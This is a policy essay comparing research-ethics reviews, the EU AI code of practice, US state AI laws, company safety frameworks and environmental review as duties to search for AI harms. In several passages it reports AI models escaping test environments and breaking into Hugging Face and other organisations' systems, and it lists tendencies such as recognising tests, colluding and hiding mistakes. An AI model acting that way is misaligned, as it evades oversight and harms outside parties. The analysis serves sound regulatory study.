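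Richard Owen and Nicola Goldberg studied the results, which Prunkl and colleagues summarise. Most applicants listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory accidents. Very few mentioned the environment, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they lacked guidance on which assessment methods to use and felt "out of their depth". The teams that considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields.

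That last finding is encouraging but doesn't prove that the specialists caused the improvement, because a team that already cared about wider effects would have been more likely to invite them. The narrow answers are easier to explain. Scientists regularly fill in laboratory safety forms, so when a form was headed "risk" they wrote what they would normally write. Stanford applicants did much the same in 14 of the 35 first-year statements, discussing matters that belonged to the existing review boards, such as study participants' consent.

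### How the designs compare

| | NeurIPS statement and checklist | Stanford review | British risk register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the research is finished | Before the institute releases the money | With the grant application |
| Consequence | Usually none, though chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases | Money waits until the review is over | Applicants had to submit a register |
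| Help offered | Written guidance and examples | Comments, conversations and later a template | Too little, according to applicants |
| Outside check | Ethics reviewers, but only for flagged papers | A panel from many departments of the same university reads every proposal chosen for funding | Some teams invited specialists themselves |

The designs differ in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one feature. But the British trial suggests that asking early, with money at stake, is not enough by itself. Its applicants could still have changed their plans, but they didn't know what to look for. At NeurIPS, authors had some guidance but had already done the work, and a good answer gained them little. Stanford combined early timing with a reason to take part and a conversation with people from other fields, and it is the only one of the three with direct reports of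 redesigned projects. Stanford's applicants also worked at a wealthy university with philosophers and sociologists nearby, which would make the process easier there than at most institutions.

Stanford's review is only partly independent. Panel members judge colleagues they may meet day to day, which is one reason their first comments are anonymous. The people who designed the review also wrote its main evaluation, though they brought in researchers from outside the panel and the funding programme to conduct the interviews. A panel that included members of affected communities would be more independent, and Bernstein and colleagues call their absence an obvious limitation.

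Scale is the main obstacle to copying the Stanford model. It handled about 160 proposals in five years, while NeurIPS received more than 9,000 papers in 2021 alone. A conference could not hold a conversation with every author, but it could use keyword searches to find papers likely to raise ethical concerns and send them to ethics reviewers early, as the 2021 organisers recommended. Funders are better placed to hold those conversations, because they see projects while researchers can still change them.

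### Looking for harm averted

None of these studies measured whether a requirement prevented harm, and doing so would be very hard. Suppose 1 in 100 AI research projects would eventually contribute to a serious harm. Stanford's first 160 proposals would then include one or two such projects, so even a perfect review would prevent too few harms to distinguish its effect from luck. The harm might also come years later, through a company that built on the published work.

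Researchers could more easily test whether projects change. A funder could randomly choose half of its successful applicants for a full review and give the rest only the written template. People who did not know which group a project was in could then compare each team's original plan with what it did. This would show whether the conversation in a full review adds anything to the template, without relying on grant holders to judge their own conduct.

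Checking whether researchers keep their commitments would be simpler still. The Stanford review's designers planned to examine each project's commitments in its annual grant report. The 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact and future plans, but doesn't mention the commitments made to the ethics panel. Adding a question about them would show, for example, whether the AI tutor was still designed for use with a teacher in the room.

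## What laws and company policies now require

NeurIPS, Stanford and the British research council wrote their rules for researchers. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are now subject to government rules and their own published safety policies. Most of these rules require companies to manage dangers that somebody has already identified. The main exception is a European code of practice, which also requires companies to look for others.

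### The EU procedure

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, applies to models with systemic risk. A company that follows the chapter works through eight steps, listed here with the numbers of the relevant measures:

1. Lighter tests (1.1, 1.2): the company runs quick tests, often automated, at points it has chosen in advance. It can define these by date, training compute, stage of development, user access or new tools, and it has to justify its choice.
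2. Listing (2.1): it lists the systemic risks the model could pose. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision makers.
3. Scenarios (2.2): it describes how each risk on the list could lead to harm.
4. Information (3.1): it gathers evidence from outside the model, for example from research papers, incident databases, forecasts of trends, expert panels and interviews with the public.
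5. Testing (3.2): it tests the model for each risk, and includes open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody expected.
6. Modelling and estimation (3.3, 3.4): it works out the paths to harm and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
7. Decision (4.1, 4.2): it compares the results with limits it set beforehand, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.
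8. Monitoring (3.5): it keeps watching for new abilities, uses and harms after release.

The company must complete the full assessment before it puts the model on the EU market. It must repeat the assessment if something, such as a near miss, a new kind of use or a better testing method, seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. If the cause is a change the company itself makes, such as giving the model a powerful new tool, it must finish the new assessment before releasing that change.

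The company puts the results in a report for the European Commission's AI Office. It must state in the report under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold, and include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's responses from each relevant test. If the model is among its most capable, the company updates the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed.

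### How far the list has to reach

Measure 2.1 comes closest to a duty to search for new harms. The company starts from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include concentration of power and damage to the environment, public mental health, economic security and animal welfare. An appendix adds 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors that can lead to harm, such as an ability to recognise tests, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and a large number of users. The company must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the EU's Scientific Panel, so outside experts can raise risks that its staff overlooked.

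The company then keeps only the systemic risks, which must be specific to the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Harm to veterans who give up human counselling for a chatbot would fall under public mental health. But much weaker models can also keep up a sympathetic conversation, so a developer could fairly argue that this harm isn't specific to advanced models and leave it out. Shopping agents that learn to fix prices together would be a better candidate if only the newest models could do it.

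The code requires a wide search at first but lets the company discard much of what it finds. The company has to explain its process and its choice of risks to the AI Office, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient risk quietly. The requirement for scenarios is looser, since their number and level of detail need only be "appropriate". One company might write a page about each risk and another a paragraph.

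### Testing for surprises

The chapter lists eight ways to gather information, from web searches to community consultations. A company can choose among them, so it could meet the requirement without speaking to the people its model affects. But it must run open-ended tests to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", which sounds like a search for unknown harms.

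However, this testing is part of analyzing risks already on the list. Someone testing a model's hacking ability may notice that it also hides its mistakes, and the company must consider such findings when it next compiles the list. But if no listed risk concerns, say, how agents bargain with one another, no tester has a particular reason to examine that. A company could close this gap by setting aside some testing time that isn't tied to any listed risk.

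The estimates can take the form of a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". This flexibility is sensible for risks that nobody can measure well, but a word is hard to check against later events. It helps that a company must consider how accurate similar assessments have been when it sets its safety margin. It can do this properly only if it keeps its old estimates and compares them with what happened.

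Outsiders have a larger role in monitoring. The company must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators may look for harms that the company never considered, so they are probably the code's best protection against a list of harms that is too narrow. The company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators but must publish those criteria.

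### Forecasts with dates

For each risk, a company usually defines tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. Measure 1.1 requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. For example, a company might write, "We think there is a 50% chance that by June 2027 one of our models will be able to carry out a cyberattack on a well-defended company without human help." The company can give a range of dates or a full set of probabilities, and must state its assumptions.

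These estimates may be the most useful part of the procedure for judging foresight. After two or three years, the AI Office will be able to see which companies predicted their own progress and which were repeatedly surprised. But the estimates cover only risks that a company has already named and divided into tiers, so the AI Office will learn little from them about how well the company finds new ones.

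Under Measure 1.3, the company reviews its whole framework at least once every 12 months after a model goes on the market. It checks whether its methods suit its current models and those it expects over the next year, and whether it has followed those methods. Incidents and major changes trigger earlier reviews, which matter more than the annual one because AI now advances a lot in a year.

### What is binding, and who has signed

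The code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act contains little detail on how to do this. A company can follow the code to show that it complies, while one that doesn't sign has to "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

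Every company with such a model must therefore assess systemic risks, but the requirement to write scenarios or do open-ended testing comes from the code. A company that hasn't signed the code could argue that a narrower search is enough. CSET still expects the code to influence what officials demand from such companies, since it shows how much detail officials have in mind.

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign. Two leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not on the list.

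The Act's duties for these models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

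The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The Office first used those powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This could matter for a duty to search, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company found a risk and left it off its list of risks.

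### Does the duty cover testing before release?

The first serious test of these powers concerns the break-ins of summer 2026, when AI models escaped from test environments. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported that the EU was investigating both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

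Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover the break-ins, because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

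The wording of the Act partly supports both sides. The exemption in Article 2 does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The escaped models did reach real organisations, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accident does not fit that definition well. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. It is hard to see why the Act would mention development if everything before release were exempt. Under the code, assessment should likewise continue throughout development, though a voluntary code can't extend the law. The lawyers' argument would also fail for any model that was already on sale when the test took place.

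If the lawyers are right, a developer would have no duty under the Act to look for dangers in its own test laboratory until it was ready to sell the model. That would be a serious gap, as the 2026 incidents show. A company that had signed the code would still have promised to search earlier, but the Commission would find it harder to punish it for breaking that promise.

### Three American state laws

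California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of this gap. It requires large developers to publish a risk management framework that also covers their internal use of models (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

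But SB 53 applies to a much shorter list of harms than the EU code. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
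- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A developer has to explain how it decides whether a model could cause such a catastrophe, so it still has to search for some harms, such as new ways a model could help a poisoner. But SB 53 does not require it to look for other kinds of harm. Election manipulation would normally fall outside the definition, and so would any harm that builds up gradually, because the deaths or damage must come from one incident.

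New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days in most cases. The EU code sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Incident reports can warn other companies, but they can't replace searching for harms in advance.

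Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped an assessment it promised to do. But if the company never promised to look for unknown harms, an auditor checking compliance with its framework would find no violation in its failure to look.

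None of the three laws appears to require a search for new kinds of harm. California's penalties may even discourage companies from promising one. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that commits to a broad search makes a promise it could break, which it could avoid by listing only three familiar dangers. The sum is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, but its lawyers will probably still advise it to promise less.

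### How a new risk gets into a company's framework

The state laws rely on companies' own frameworks, so it matters how those frameworks deal with dangers they don't yet cover. Most frameworks cover two to four areas, usually drawn from cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Few companies explain why they left other areas out, according to Stelling and colleagues.

Under its framework, OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that AI adds something to an existing danger. These criteria keep the list manageable, but some of them hinder the discovery of new harms. People can rarely measure a harm they have only just noticed, so the company may not track it closely until someone develops a test. A slow harm that society could reverse with enough effort, such as the loss of counselling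 services, would not qualify.

In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI provided for a "dedicated workstream" to find and add new categories of risk, and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. The later version that Stelling and colleagues assessed no longer commits the company to looking for new categories. OpenAI may still do this work, but outsiders can't hold it to the earlier commitment.

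Cohere, a Canadian developer, keeps its list short for a different reason. It excludes nuclear and radiological risks, and AI systems that copy themselves or act on their own, because it considers the research on them too immature. Research on a new danger is always immature at first, so this is a poor reason to stop looking, though it is a fair reason not to put a number on the risk.

Meta's framework describes the clearest way to add a new risk. The company holds workshops with experts to think through possible threats, says these may reveal entirely new areas of risk, and commits to designing tests for any new threats they identify. But it doesn't say how often it holds the workshops. Stelling and colleagues also object that the process for adding a risk starts only when a model can enable someone to carry out a threat from beginning to end, so the warning may come late.

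### The December 2025 scores

Stelling and colleagues, working with SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice, 10% if it barely did, and 100% if it met the highest standard. One criterion was whether the company commits to finding previously unknown risks, for example through open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour without a fixed list of what to look for.

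Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on this, and nobody scored more than 10%. Amazon and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, mention that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says that it may test for emerging ones. Scores for risk identification as a whole were higher, because they also cover the classification of known risks and the modelling of how harm could happen:

| Company | Risk identification | Whole framework |
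|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 34% |
| Meta | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 16% |
| G42 | 17% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 11% |
| Amazon | 11% | 18% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 18% |
| Naver | 7% | 10% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 47% for risk identification and 54% overall. This suggests that most companies could improve a good deal without inventing anything. The exception is finding unknown risks, where no company has a good commitment for the others to copy. The evaluators suggest that a suitable process for finding them could be as simple as continually reviewing research papers.

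The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, not what they do or how well they do it. Anthropic, for example, described its open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but got no credit for it because the evaluators counted only frameworks. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, yet released Grok 4 without the usual report. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Still, strict marking alone is unlikely to explain nine zeros, since even a passing mention would have earned 10%.

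The result is odd given the EU code, because seven of the 12 companies have signed its safety chapter and so agreed to look beyond the four compulsory risks. They may describe this search in the complete framework they must give the AI Office. But Measure 10.2 requires them to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and lets them remove commercially sensitive details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies are searching in private or have not yet started.

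Several frameworks changed around the time of the evaluation. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it may share unredacted documents with them. Google DeepMind made its plans for monitoring after release less specific, and added that it could consider competitors' models when judging how much risk it was adding. Neither company gave a clear public reason. Anthropic published version 3 of its policy in February 2026 and explained at length why it had removed its promise to pause development even if others did not. A revised edition of the evaluation mentions this change but still scores version 2.2, so Anthropic's figures don't describe its current policy.

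SB 53 should make unexplained changes to frameworks rarer. It requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. If a company's framework dropped its mention of a team that looked for new risks, as OpenAI's did, the company would now have to say why.

### Who must search, when and for what

| | Who | When | For what | Publicity | Penalty |
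|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Throughout the model's life, though lawyers dispute the period before release | Systemic risks, with no closed list | Mostly confidential reports to the AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; possible recall |
| EU code of practice | Companies that have signed | At set points, before release and after major changes; framework review every year | Four named risks and any other systemic risks the company identifies | Full report to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | None of its own, but the Act's penalties still apply |
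| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Before release of a new model; framework review every year | Three named kinds of catastrophe | Public framework and model reports; confidential summaries on internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | From January 2027; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Mainly catastrophic risks | Public frameworks | In New York, up to $1 million for a first violation |
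| Companies' own frameworks | Companies that choose to publish one | At points each company chooses | Usually two to four named areas | Varies; some publish test results | Loss of reputation, unless a law makes the promises binding |

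## What a standing obligation costs and how it can go wrong

The fines for ignoring a duty to search for harms are public, but the cost of complying with one is hard to find. Most published figures are for other duties, and the longest record of what happens when a government requires people to look for harms in advance comes from American environmental law.

### Direct costs

One figure cited for the initial cost of complying with the EU AI Act is €319,000 for a company that sells a "high-risk" system, the Act's term for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring. Wondrasek, in *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB and What Happens*, traces the figure to a joint industry statement that cites the European Commission's impact assessment. The figure includes the cost of a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. But Commission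 staff said their estimate excluded that cost because most companies that make AI already have such a system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

Neither version covers a frontier developer's duty to assess systemic risk. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gave a preliminary cost estimate for general-purpose models under an earlier draft of the law, but warned that there were very few data points and no technical standards on which to base costs. Developers now have a code of practice, but none appears to have published what it spends on following it. The Commission also doesn't appear to have published what it costs the AI Office to check an assessment.

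In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simpler technical documentation for small and mid-sized firms, which it expected to save them at least €225 million a year, Eunews (2025) reported. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of digital laws. Neither estimate shows how much of the paperwork helped anyone find a harm.

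Expert time is the easiest cost of a search to calculate. If 25 experts each spend four days on a horizon scan at an assumed $1,500 a day, they cost $150,000. Delay can cost far more. If a new model would bring in $5 billion a year, holding it back for two weeks postpones about $190 million of revenue, although the company loses less than that if customers keep paying for the old model. A search that runs alongside development is therefore much cheaper than one that starts when the product is ready.

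### Fifty years of environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before they carry out, fund or permit them. As Dobkin (2025) explains, it doesn't limit what an agency may finally choose, but it demands a "hard look" at the effects and an open decision. Agencies use three forms of review:

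| | Share of reviews | Median cost at the Energy Department | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion, for routine kinds of action | About 95% | Not tracked | A day or two at the Energy Department, 177 days on average at the Forest Service |
| Environmental assessment, to find out whether effects could be significant | Under 5% | $65,000 | Median of nine months at the Energy Department |
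| Environmental impact statement, for significant effects | Under 1% | $1.4 million | Median of 2.2 years across the government in 2024 |

Most of these figures come from GAO's audit *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014). They cover what the Department of Energy paid contractors between 2003 and 2012 and leave out the cost of its own staff. A few very expensive statements, including one that cost $85 million, pull the average up to $6.6 million. Even so, in limited data from the department (2013), preparing a statement cost well under 1% of the project's total cost. A developer that spent $1 billion on a model could spend several million dollars on a search and stay within that proportion.

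The statements have grown far longer than the government intended. Its rules set a normal limit of 150 pages for the text, or 300 for an unusually complex proposal. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020), from the White House office that oversees the law, found a median of 447 pages and an average of 661. Appendices added 1,042 pages on average. Only about 19% of the 2018 statements were within 150 pages, even without the summaries and lists of contributors, which don't count towards the limit.

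Agencies now complete environmental impact statements faster, however. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the median time fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline, which agencies can extend. Of the 1,903 statements completed from 2010 to 2024, 15 took between 13 and 14 years, including any pauses in the work. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends such reviews, argues that they are rarely the main reason a project is late.

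Some evidence suggests that the reviews change decisions. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment on United States federal environmental* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 impact statements from 22 years and found that public comments had led to substantive changes in 62% of cases. In 45 of them, agencies changed their plans for reducing damage and credited the comments. That is a much better record than that of the AI conference statements, but it relies on agencies' own explanations, and an agency that wants to look responsive has a reason to credit the public. The study also doesn't show how much environmental damage the changes prevented.

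Reviews may also change an agency by changing whom it hires. If an agency has to study fish, it must hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish and will speak up for them in other meetings. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) cites research that found this at the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. An AI company that had to write about fraud or mental health every few months might likewise hire people who know about them, and having those people on staff could be more valuable than the documents.

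### How far a review has to reach

On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed what a review must cover. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways had studied the line's construction and operation, but had not fully analysed the extra drilling at one end and the refining at the other. An appeals court said it should have, because those effects were foreseeable and the board could have refused permission. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8 to 0.

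Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that agencies need not study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one under review, especially if other people would start them and the agency doesn't regulate them. Bloomberg Law notes that "reasonable foreseeability" alone does not bring such a project into the review. Distant effects of the project under review can still count, such as run-off that harms fish many miles away. Judges must also largely accept an agency's decision about how far its review should extend.

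A similar rule for AI would let a developer study its model and ignore most of what other people do with it. When the Department of Veterans Affairs cuts counselling because an app is popular, it makes a separate decision that the developer doesn't control. Many of the harms of AI come from such decisions, so the rule would defeat much of the purpose of a search. But the Court was dealing with a real problem, because a duty to trace every foreseeable effect never ends.

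Three justices suggested a more useful test in a separate opinion. They would first ask whether the agency has the power to change or refuse a project because of the effect, and then whether the effect is too remote. For AI, the first question could be whether the developer can do anything about the harm. A developer could require the department to keep human appointments available as a condition of using the app, so the developer should consider the loss of counselling. It can do little about a fall in wages that dozens of companies' models jointly cause, and a public body is better placed to study that.

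Kranz and Perls expect the ruling to cause new disputes about segmentation, in which an agency splits one project into several so that each looks harmless. AI companies could similarly split a large change into small updates. Kranz and Perls also warn that agencies may cause more lawsuits and longer delays if they use the ruling to cut reviews and public comment sharply.

### Where the comparison fails

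An ecologist can walk a railway's planned route and count the streams it will cross. A general-purpose model has no fixed location or purpose, so its developer must first decide what to study. An agency that reviews a railway usually doesn't earn money from it, whereas an AI developer searches for faults in its own product. The public can read an impact statement and challenge it in court, but never sees most of what developers send to the AI Office.

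The timescales also differ. At the rate METR measured in 2026, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 150-fold during a median environmental review. Finally, a railway is hard to move once it is built, so it makes sense to do most of the checking beforehand. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, which makes monitoring after release more worthwhile. Environmental review is therefore better evidence of how organisations behave under a duty to look for harms than of how long an AI search should take.

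### Box-ticking and false assurance

People who have to fill in a form learn what answers will be accepted. Prunkl and colleagues warned that impact statements could make ethics look like an afterthought. Britain's national research funder dropped a similar section from its applications because it wanted researchers to build impact into the project. But at NeurIPS, most authors stopped discussing social impact once the separate section was no longer compulsory.

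Long forms probably make this worse, since a team can answer 80 questions without thinking hard about any of them. On a better form, the team would state what it changed because of the search or, if it changed nothing, which finding came closest to prompting a change. An outsider could then pick a few forms at random and spend a day looking for a serious harm that each one missed.

A completed form can also make people less careful. Prunkl and colleagues point out that authors and readers may feel safe even when a statement underestimates some risks and omits others. No study seems to have measured how often this happens, though the people who used an AI tool to list a chatbot's risks were afterwards more willing to recommend the chatbot. To reduce the danger, every search report could list on its first page what nobody examined and when the findings expire. Regulators could also forbid companies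 from advertising a completed search as proof of safety.

### Documents written for a judge

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) found that opponents had challenged only one in 450 environmental review decisions in court, and GAO reports that the government wins most cases. The fear of a lawsuit still affects what agencies write, because one case can hold up many projects. The Washington Examiner's account of the GAO audit, *Federal agencies can’t track costs or benefits of National Environmental Policy Act*, says agencies have an incentive to produce "litigation-proof" statements. The Council on Environmental Quality has observed that this may add cost and time without necessarily improving the documents.

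An AI company may be more tempted to write nothing down. If an engineer records that a hidden instruction could empty a customer's bank account, and one later does, the customer's lawyer will want to show that page to a jury. Ramakrishnan's point that liability discourages investigation applies especially to a written list of everything that might go wrong.

The Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU code includes a partial answer, the principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the code is voluntary, and the principle covers incidents that have already happened, not searches for possible harms. American aviation offers more protection. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report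 promptly. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

A law on AI searches could borrow this approach. Courts could consider what a company did about a danger it had listed, but they would not treat the listing itself as proof of fault. They could also count a failure to search as carelessness. Keeping the whole record secret would go too far, because an injured person may have no other way to find out that the company knew about the danger.

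### Lists that help the wrong people

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes several kinds of risk that arise from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard is a specific piece of information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone makes already available information more dangerous by pointing out that it matters.

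A list of harms can easily create an attention hazard. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The people who gave those warnings were trying to prevent attacks. Journalists later found the memo on a computer in Kabul.

The usual reply is to restrict who sees the details. A company that finds a flaw in personal agents could publish that hidden instructions can trigger payments, but send the working example only to other agent makers, banks and the regulator. Software researchers already do something like this when they tell a manufacturer about a flaw and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing it. A deadline doesn't suit every case, because people's vulnerability to a virus can't be repaired the way a program can.

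A company can also use secrecy to hide something embarrassing, so someone outside the company should check what it removes from its list of harms. Most entries on such a list, including double payments, crowded restaurants and lost counselling services, would not help a criminal, so there is little reason to keep them secret.

### Too many alarms

When most warnings turn out to be nothing, people stop responding to them, as has happened with hospital alarms. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, said in 2013 that an estimated 85% to 99% of alarm signals needed no clinical response. It had also received reports of 80 deaths in alarm-related events over three and a half years, though staff becoming used to ignoring alarms was only one of the causes.

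Nobody seems to have published comparable data on AI safety teams. A team could collect it by recording how many searches each trigger set off and how many of those led to a change. If one trigger produces 40 searches and no changes, the team should raise the threshold or replace the full search with a screen. Triggers for very rare and very severe harms need different treatment, because even a good one can be expected to produce 40 empty searches. For these, it helps to plant an invented danger occasionally and see whether staff still notice it.

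### Large firms and friendly investigators

A fixed cost is hardest on small companies. The disputed €319,000 would be about 6% of annual revenue for a firm with revenue of €5 million, and less than 0.002% for one with €20 billion. KIBV (2026), a German AI industry association, quotes a mid-sized company that had spent "enormous resources" on compliance without improving its product. A small legal technology firm told the association that it could not even study the roughly one thousand pages of rules. The second complaint is easy to believe, although an industry lobby will naturally choose its worst cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which supports audits, acknowledges that startups unable to afford even a basic audit might give up on launching a product.

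The EU code allows simpler procedures for smaller companies. This works for reporting and paperwork, but small companies should still have to search for harms, because they can also release a dangerous model. A regulator could help by providing free tests and a short template, or by paying part of the cost.

Large companies also have an advantage in being able to influence who investigates them and how. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what followed when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers may well have done excellent work,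 but they weren't free to follow up on unexpected findings.

The break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, because the law defines a critical safety incident too narrowly. A public body could limit this kind of capture by choosing the investigators from an approved list, paying them from a levy on developers, and rotating them. Investigators should also be able to add questions after they arrive.

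### Designs that deal with several problems at once

**Shared searches.** If 12 companies each spend $200,000 studying how criminals might hijack personal agents, they will spend $2.4 million, much of it on finding the same things. A joint study could cover the common dangers, and each company could then examine what is different about its own product. The EU code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and doesn't make them repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. American agencies similarly use programmatic reviews, which are broad studies that later, narrower reviews can build on. Clean Air Task Force (2026) found that using these effectively can speed up reviews of clean energy projects. But if a joint study misses a danger, all 12 companies will miss it, so at least one team should work separately.

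**An independent public body** has no product to sell, and it can compare confidential findings that competitors would not show one another. It could also run the joint studies, which would make it harder for companies to use the meetings to coordinate prices or launches. The fate of the Office of Technology Assessment suggests that such a body needs a secure budget and a way to answer urgent questions in weeks. It would still depend on developers for access unless the law gave it a right to test their models.

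Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what they could see, how many questions they could ask and how much computing power they had. More questions and computing power helped the auditors estimate whether a model favoured one group of people over another, and helped more than seeing the model's internal calculations did. But the auditors needed to see those calculations to catch a developer who passed off one answer as another. The audited models in both tests were small, so the exact results may not hold for frontier systems. Still, a company that refuses to open up its model could sometimes offer more testing instead, though in other cases that would be a poor substitute.

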